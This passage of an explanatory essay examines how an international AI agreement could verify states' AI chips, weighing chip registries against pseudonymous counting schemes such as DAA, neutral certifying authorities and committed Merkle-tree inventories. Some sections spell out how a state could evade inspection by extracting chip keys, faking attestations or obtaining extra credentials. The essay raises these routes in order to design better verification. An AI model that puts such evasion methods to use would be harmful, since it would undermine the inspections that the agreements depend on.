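Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were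 Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

The bill was close to passage in early December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December.

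The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March might not create a registry. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a chip security mechanism, which includes periodic audits at the buyer's site as one of several options. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for periodic visits, so inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. This objection is sound and applies equally to an international agreement.

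The bill covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, but not chips that stay in the United States. An agreement that binds countries equally would have to cover those too, and American companies would then face the same questions about their chips that Washington now wants to ask foreign buyers.

China has objected to American tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese officials have warned it against adding tracking features. NVIDIA replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Unlike a kill switch, a location check does not stop a chip from working. But a Chinese operator would have to run an American company's software and regularly send that company data about its servers,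 to help enforce controls designed to keep the best chips out of China. Tracking under an agreement would apply to both sides, though China would still have reason to object if NVIDIA alone ran the service.

### What identifiers reveal about a state

A registry that helps inspectors find missing chips would also help a rival intelligence agency. It would show what a state had bought, how many chips it had and where it kept them. Changes over time might reveal that the state had begun a large project or moved chips to a military site. In a war, an enemy could use the list of sites to choose targets.

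Even a few serial numbers can reveal a lot if manufacturers assign them in order. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured equipment. For August 1942 their estimate was 327 tanks. German records later showed 342, whereas conventional intelligence had put the figure at 1,550. If the numbers run from 1 to N and the highest of k observed numbers is m, a good estimate is

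N ≈ m + m/k − 1.

If a state's chips are numbered in sequence, a rival that saw attestations from 20 of them, the highest numbered 9,500, would estimate a fleet of 9,974. A registry can avoid revealing the fleet's size this way by using random identifiers, such as a hash of each chip's public key. That doesn't help if the rival can see the whole registry and count the entries.

Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information, but consider this a smaller danger than a race to superintelligence. Their agreement also requires owners to concentrate their chips in monitored facilities, so inspectors would have to know the sites anyway. Some of the information is already hard to hide, because manufacturers know whom they supply and satellites can photograph large data centres. Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other where they based their missiles,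 which were much more obvious targets.

These replies are more convincing about the location of large sites than about the exact number and movements of chips. A satellite image cannot show how many chips a building contains or which of them came from another site. Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with keeping models, data and code confidential, and a system could protect these while exposing the size of a fleet. Scher and Thiergart note that remote checks might reveal only a chip's general location. States could also limit who sees the registry, for example by giving it to a neutral authority or keeping the entries hidden until inspectors need them.

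### Copied keys and moved chips

Identification also fails if the owner can copy a chip's key. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem for location checks, because anyone with the key, including a dishonest state, can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

1. Its engineers extract the private key from a chip in a declared data centre.
2. They put the key in an ordinary computer at the same site, which answers all challenges in the chip's name.
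3. They move the chip to a secret site and never let it attest again.

The replies then come from the right place, without suspicious delays, and the registry shows nothing wrong. A search for duplicates finds nothing either, because the original chip sends no replies.

Such an attack is more plausible here than in the cases the TPM's designers had in mind, because the inspected state owns the chips and can take thousands of them to a laboratory. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's protections address basic physical attacks, but they treat sophisticated ones as out of scope. An attacker may not need to open the chip if the time it takes to sign leaks information about the key, as happened with some TPMs.

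Individual identities still limit the damage from extracted keys. A state can use each copied key to fake the attestations of only one moved chip, so to hide 1,000 chips it has to extract 1,000 keys without being caught. If the chips attested anonymously and nobody could count them, the state could use one extracted key to fake the attestations of all 1,000.

Inspectors also need physical evidence. Scher and Thiergart propose that they visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there. An inspector who counts the GPUs will find one missing even if a computer with a copied key fools a remote server. States could take these measures immediately, while location checks built into chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

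The owner might fill the empty slot with a broken or cheaper chip. To catch this, inspectors could choose a chip at random, disconnect it from the network and have it sign in front of them. In case someone had hidden a small computer in the casing, they could also give it a timed calculation that only a working chip of the declared model could finish. A tamper-evident seal would show at the next visit whether anybody had removed the chip. Inspectors could also check power meters, because a missing chip draws no electricity, although a heater could make up the difference.

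Stronger enclosures would reduce the need for visits. Scher and Thiergart describe one that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test a version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that states could circumvent monitoring in both the chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. They therefore want to combine these methods with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which could help expose a state that copies thousands of keys because many people would have to keep the secret.

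If inspectors can rely on cameras and seals, a serial number engraved on each chip would serve most purposes of a registry, as the marks on missiles did under New START. A cryptographic identity is harder than a label to transfer to another chip, and it lets inspectors check thousands of chips between visits. Inspectors would still have to visit, because only someone at the site can confirm that the key and the chip are still in the same place.

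## The case for pseudonymous or anonymous AI chips

A state that regards its AI chips as part of its military power may refuse an agreement that gives a rival a list of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with AI agreements, treats location as the clearest case. It accepts that inspectors would gain a lot from finding every chip in its declared place, but expects that armed forces that depend on the chips will not want a rival to know where they all are. Even in peacetime, the locations would help someone plan a cyber attack.

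Secrecy of this kind has obstructed arms control before. Saddam Hussein hindered United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to collect information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. Early in negotiations, North Korea faced a demand to declare all its nuclear sites. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, point out that if it had complied and the talks had then collapsed, the United States would have kept a list of targets.

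States do not always refuse disclosure, as New START showed. A state loses nothing by disclosing what a rival already knows. Rivals already know most of what disclosure would reveal about large civilian data centres, but not about chips at military sites.

The conflict is also smaller if inspectors learn only what they need. Scher and Thiergart have inspectors at a data centre check unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present, and count the chips to confirm that all are accounted for. Pseudonyms might let inspectors count the chips without identifying them.

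Nobody seems to have proposed DAA, group signatures or certified pseudonyms for inspecting AI chips. Proposals usually assume that chips have lasting identities. For example, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes putting each chip's public key in a registry, so that inspectors could check attestations against an ownership record. The nearest precedent is *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for collecting performance data from GPUs without revealing their users to the chip's designer. It mentions that anonymous attestation or EPID could show that the data came from a genuine GPU, but the researchers did not build this part. The designs below therefore extrapolate from TPMs and nuclear arms control, and nobody has tested them on AI chips.

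Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 chips in one state, and each chip has received one credential. In the latest inspection period, 9,940 chips attest. The state has moved the other 60 to a secret site, where they never attest. If the chips had lasting identities, inspectors would compare the 9,940 keys with the registry and identify the 60 missing chips and the site where each last attested.

### A neutral authority that certifies pseudonyms

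A Privacy CA could hold the registry on behalf of both sides and certify one new attestation key per chip in each inspection period. At the end of the period, it would tell inspectors how many registered chips had not requested a certificate.

Inspectors see 9,940 pseudonyms and learn that 60 chips are missing. The authority also knows which 60. The agreement could allow the authority to name them if, for instance, the state has not explained the gap within thirty days. The chips that reported would stay unidentified.

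A simpler version needs no pseudonyms. The authority checks every attestation itself and tells inspectors only that 9,940 different chips reported. This would work with current NVIDIA GPUs, whose attestation format has no pseudonymous mode, because the chips could keep using their lasting identities. But inspectors would have to trust the authority for the whole count.

The registry could leave out the chips' locations. A thief who copied it would then learn how many chips the state has, and which models, but not where they are. But the authority could no longer say where a missing chip had last been, unless the state had deposited the locations in sealed form.

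### One DAA pseudonym for each period

With DAA, no authority has to know which chip is behind a pseudonym. The agreement fixes a basename for each period, such as the agreement's title followed by "first quarter of 2027", and each chip signs once under it. Inspectors use the same basename at every site, so a chip that signs at two sites shows the same pseudonym at both, and inspectors count it once. In the next quarter every chip has a new pseudonym, which inspectors cannot connect with the old one.

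In the example, inspectors receive 9,940 distinct values. They know that 60 chips are missing, but not which ones or where they used to be.

*Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar method that has worked at scale for users of the search engine Cliqz. It was designed to let them contribute data anonymously without letting anyone flood the system with false entries. Each basename contains the current time period and a number from 0 to N − 1, so a user can send N unlinkable messages per period. Message N + 1 has to reuse a basename, and the collector recognises the repeat and drops it. Setting N to 1 would limit each chip to one message per period, which is the rule inspectors need.

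The system was in production for a few million users. It ran DAA in ordinary software without a TPM, so it proved nothing about anyone's hardware, but it suggests that the counting takes little computation. Checking a signature took 6.8 milliseconds, so one processor core could check all 9,940 in just over a minute.

Inspectors would still have to find out why 60 chips were silent, since some may have broken. Cankaya describes this difficulty in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A technical mismatch does not show whether cheating or a fault caused it. If a state can always blame a fault, it has less reason to fear detection, but if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

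The state could settle the matter by handing over the broken chips. Inspectors would check the serial numbers against the issuer's records, destroy the chips and lower the expected total. Only chips that no longer work would lose their anonymity. If the state could not produce 60 chips, inspectors would have good evidence of a violation but would not know which site to search.

### Signatures that nobody can link

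If each chip picks a random base for every signature, inspectors can count the signatures but can't tell how many chips made them. The state can have 60 of its 9,940 declared chips sign twice, giving inspectors the 10,000 valid signatures they expect. A single chip could even produce all 10,000 in about 33 minutes, at 0.2 seconds per signature, a typical speed for a TPM 2.0.

The signatures prove only that at least one genuine chip exists. They could still help an inspector check whether the machine in front of them contains a genuine chip with approved software. They cannot help find missing chips, because the design prevents inspectors from telling whether two signatures came from the same chip.

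### A sealed inventory that inspectors open in part

Committed declarations are another way to hide chips. The state writes a complete inventory but publishes only a short hash of it. It cannot change the inventory afterwards without changing the hash, and it reveals only the entries that inspectors select. Philippe and colleagues designed such a scheme for North Korea, whose diplomats could have brought a declaration of every nuclear site to the talks as a single number on a piece of paper.

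The scheme uses a Merkle tree. The state hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To open one entry, the state reveals it and the neighbouring hash at each level. Inspectors recompute the root and compare it with the published one. A tree for 10,000 chips has 14 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof for one entry takes 448 bytes. Inspectors learn nothing from it about the other 9,999 entries, provided that each entry contains a random number. Without that number, they could guess an entry's contents, hash the guess and look for a match.

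If this scheme were applied to AI chips, each entry would give a chip's public key and its place in a data centre. Inspectors would choose entries at random and the state would open them. Each chosen chip would then have to be in its listed place and produce a signature that matches its public key. If 60 of 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to choose about 490 entries for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, and a sample of that size would include about three on average.

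Each inspection therefore exposes about 5 per cent of the inventory. Because each one draws a new random sample, inspectors would have seen about 40 per cent of the entries after ten inspections. A state that seldom moves its chips would gradually lose most of its secrecy, although more slowly than with an open registry.

A dishonest state might enter one real chip twice to fill the place of a missing one. To prevent this, the agreement can tie each position in the tree to one credential number, so that no chip has two entries. Philippe and colleagues similarly divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points and give each point its own place in the tree, even though they expect only 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea proves whether it listed a site there. A listed site can wait for an ordinary inspection, but inspectors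 go to an unlisted one immediately, which gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to objects that move. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead. With each new entry, the state proves in zero knowledge that the change obeys the treaty, for example that the warhead has not gone to a forbidden place. Each commitment combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so neither country has to rely on the other's standard. An agreement with China could also include the Chinese standard, SM3. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

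These proofs are only as reliable as the data behind them. Perry and Zhukov expect both countries' warhead databases to be accurate, because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and keeping a convincing false database is expensive. The argument is weaker for AI chips. If a cloud company loses 60 of its 10,000 GPUs, it loses money but endangers nobody, so its records may contain honest mistakes that look like violations.

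### Finding the site without opening the inventory

The state can also commit to how many chips each site has. For a site with n chips it picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^n · h^r,

where g and h are fixed elements of a group and nobody knows which power of g equals h. The random number hides n, but the state cannot later claim a different n. If inspectors multiply the commitments for three sites, they get

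C₁ · C₂ · C₃ = g^(n₁+n₂+n₃) · h^(r₁+r₂+r₃).

The state reveals only the sum of the three random numbers. Inspectors can now confirm that the sites add up to 10,000 without learning the size of any of them. (The state must also prove that no site has a negative number of chips, or it could inflate one site and cancel the excess at another.)

Suppose the state has committed to having 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 chips at three sites, but the national DAA count is 9,940. Inspectors select the second site, and the state opens its commitment to 3,000 chips there. If inspectors collect only 2,940 pseudonyms, all 60 missing chips belong to that site, and the state can keep the other two numbers secret. Knowing which site is short makes up for much of what inspectors lose by not knowing which chips are missing. The DAA count also helps the sealed inventory, because if the state moves chips to a site just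 before inspectors arrive, the same pseudonyms appear at two sites.

| Design | What inspectors receive | What they learn about the 60 missing chips | What the state reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities | 9,940 known keys | Which chips they are, and where each last reported | The identity and history of every chip |
| Neutral authority | 9,940 certified pseudonyms | That 60 are missing, and which ones if the authority names them | The total, and the whole registry if the authority leaks it |
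| DAA with one basename per period | 9,940 distinct pseudonyms | That 60 are missing | The total, and movements between inspected sites within one period |
| Unlinkable signatures | 10,000 valid signatures, if 60 chips sign twice | Nothing | That it has at least one genuine chip |
| Committed inventory | One hash, then about 490 opened entries | A 95 per cent chance of identifying at least one | The total, and about 5 per cent of the entries per inspection |

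### What the count depends on

A state cannot add pseudonyms by copying the secrets of chips that inspectors already count. A pseudonym depends only on the chip's secret and the basename, so a chip and its copy show the same one. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips and moves 60 of them elsewhere. If engineers extract the secrets of 60 remaining chips and run them in software, inspectors still count 9,940. If they extract the secrets of the 60 moved chips instead, software can answer in those chips' place and the count stays at 10,000. As with a registry, this takes one extraction for each hidden chip.

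The count also fails if a chip has more than one credential. Sixty chips with two credentials each would produce 60 extra pseudonyms and close the gap. TPM 1.2 made this possible because a chip could derive a new DAA secret by changing a counter. Camenisch advised an issuer to compare the pseudonym a chip shows during Join with the chip's earlier ones. The issuer should renew a credential for a pseudonym it has already accepted, but might refuse one for a new pseudonym. Under an agreement, it would have to refuse unless the chip's earlier credential could no longer be counted.

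Replacing the issuer's own key can cause the same problem. Catarineu and colleagues changed theirs every three days, and each change reset every user's limit. If an issuer changed its key mid-quarter, a chip could sign once under each key and inspectors would count it twice. The issuer should therefore change keys only between quarters, when it can also leave out chips that inspectors have destroyed.

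Like a registry, an anonymous count depends on factory monitoring for a trusted total, because inspectors would not notice the absence of a chip that never received a credential. No counting design can therefore hide a state's total capacity from inspectors. An anonymous count can hide how the state distributes its chips and how it moves them between periods. It can also hide the state's suppliers if all makers' chips receive credentials under one issuer key. But a weak chip would then count as much as a powerful one, so inspectors would probably insist on a separate key for each performance class.

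The most serious limitation is that a pseudonym does not show where a chip is. The 60 chips at the secret site could send their signatures through a declared data centre, and the count would come to 10,000. Inspectors could time the replies, as they would with an identifiable chip, but that would reveal the location the state wanted to hide. Hiding the location with an anonymity network would make timing useless. Penrose sends its data through Tor, a network that passes each message through several computers, and 70 per cent of the messages arrived within two seconds. A two-second reply shows only that a chip is within 200,000 kilometres, a range that covers the whole Earth.

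*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that specialised hardware could monitor each chip strictly while hiding its exact location. An anonymous count would then show that all 10,000 chips were still under monitoring, so their location would matter less. The monitoring hardware would have to be very reliable, and it is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls verification the most technically demanding kind of hardware governance, because it has to provide enough evidence while protecting secrets. It finds that the protected computing areas in current AI chips need more research before governments could depend on them.

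### The objections to a Privacy CA under an agreement

The objections that led the Trusted Computing Group to add DAA carry different weight for AI chips. Camenisch's objection that a Privacy CA must always be online largely does not apply. If a million chips each needed one certificate a month, the authority would issue only one every 2.6 seconds. It could process requests in batches, go offline for weeks, and keep its signing key in a vault that opens only when officials from both sides are present.

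Counting requests is also simpler under an agreement, because each chip needs exactly one certificate per period. The authority does not have to guess at a limit and can refuse a second request in the same period without harming anyone. If there is only one authority, it also does not have to exchange warnings about compromised chips with competitors.

An agreement can also settle who pays for the authority and who is liable for its mistakes. Governments already fund the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect nuclear material, and certifying a few million chips would cost little compared with their price.

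Collusion and theft matter much more when the parties are rival states. A shop could use a Privacy CA's records to track its customers, but few shops would commit a crime to get them. A registry of a rival's AI chips would be a major target for any intelligence agency, which could bribe the authority's staff, break into its computers or recruit someone before the authority hired them. If the registry included locations, a single copy would reveal where all the chips were.

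The inspected state also has a reason to corrupt the authority. If an employee secretly certified 60 keys held in software, the count would rise to 10,000 and inspectors would not notice.

The authority could reduce these risks by encrypting its records so that opening them requires a key from each side, and by requiring an official from each side to approve every batch of certificates. It could also destroy the record linking chips to pseudonyms at the end of each period in which no chips were missing, because the certificates expire then too. These measures would help against theft of old records, but not against someone who watches the authority while it works.

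### Who could be the issuer

DAA avoids giving anyone such a registry of pseudonyms, but it needs an honest issuer. Chip makers are an awkward choice because each is under some government's jurisdiction. If NVIDIA issued credentials for chips in the United States, China might suspect it of giving credentials to software to hide that American chips were missing. The United States would suspect Huawei of doing the same for chips in China. Cankaya doubts that rivals will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own.

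DAA allows each side to issue the credentials for the other side's chips, with American inspectors giving credentials to chips in China and Chinese inspectors to chips in the United States. Each side could then rely on the count, because it had issued the credentials itself. The inspected state would not have to trust the issuer with its secrets, because a DAA issuer cannot recognise its credentials in use. A Privacy CA would require that trust, which would make the same arrangement unacceptable.

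The issuer would still see each chip's lasting identity once, during Join, along with the maker's name on its certificate. Join could take place at the factory or at a port, before the owner sends the chips to their sites, so that the issuer doesn't learn where they go. The state could bring chips already in data centres to a neutral place in batches, though this would lose considerable computing time. Inspectors should count the chips by hand anyway, and could do so during Join. Otherwise, a maker in the inspected state could certify 10,060 lasting keys for 10,000 chips and keep the spare keys in software, and an issuer that checked only certificates would not notice.

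Catarineu and colleagues consider two ways a hostile issuer could try to undermine the anonymity. The issuer could let only a few users join, so that any signature must come from one of them, or, as in Rudolph's attack, it could show different public keys to different users. The first attack is unattractive in their system because a company that turns away everyone but its target loses everyone else's data. An inspecting state would lose less, but the inspected state would know at once that its chips had been refused and could suspend the inspection. To counter the second attack, users fetch the keys anonymously and check that they do not change before their expiry date. An agreement could go further and include the issuer's public key in its text, so that every host would reject any other key.

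The issuer might also invent a violation by claiming to have issued 10,060 credentials when it had issued 10,000. The state would need a record of every credential, signed by both sides, to disprove this.

Today's NVIDIA GPUs would need at least new firmware, and perhaps new hardware, to make DAA signatures, but committed inventories and the simple form of the neutral authority could begin with existing chips.

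### Chips made by a rival

Anonymous signatures do not protect China from the United States if an American chip hides its serial number in them. *Anonymous Attestation with Subverted TPMs* (Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, 2017) proposed a protocol that keeps attestations anonymous even if the chip is subverted in this way. Such designs rely on an honest host, which suits an inspected state because it controls its own servers. If the host also holds a share of the secret, the state cannot create extra pseudonyms by changing that share, because the issuer certifies the combined secret and a new share would require a new credential.

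However, GPUs in a large cluster also exchange huge amounts of data with one another without going through the host. A state that feared hidden messages would have to monitor those connections as well.

Inspectors have the opposite concern, that a chip made in the inspected state may give false attestations. Cankaya would treat any processor as untrusted, even after an inspection, unless the side relying on it made it domestically. Under this rule, China could not rely on attestations from NVIDIA's chips, and the United States could not rely on Huawei's. Baker and colleagues also regard untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into AI chips. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is more hopeful about protected computing on commercial chips, but considers auditing the hardware the biggest problem. Pseudonyms neither cause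 nor solve the problem of false attestations, because a chip can give them whether or not it is identified.

If neither side trusts the chips, inspectors can watch the data centre's connections instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all the data entering or leaving a cluster. An auditor can later challenge the operator to submit the data behind a given hash to a secure facility, which checks it for compliance without revealing it. The design uses passive splitters in the optical fibres, so it needs no processor that both sides trust. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Inspectors learn nothing about individual chips, which answers much of the state's objection.

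The method works only at data centres that inspectors know about. In an online discussion of Cankaya's working paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a state could build data centres that nobody monitored, so the two sides would need chip tracking they both trusted. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem, but left it out of the proposal and thought the solutions were more political than technical.
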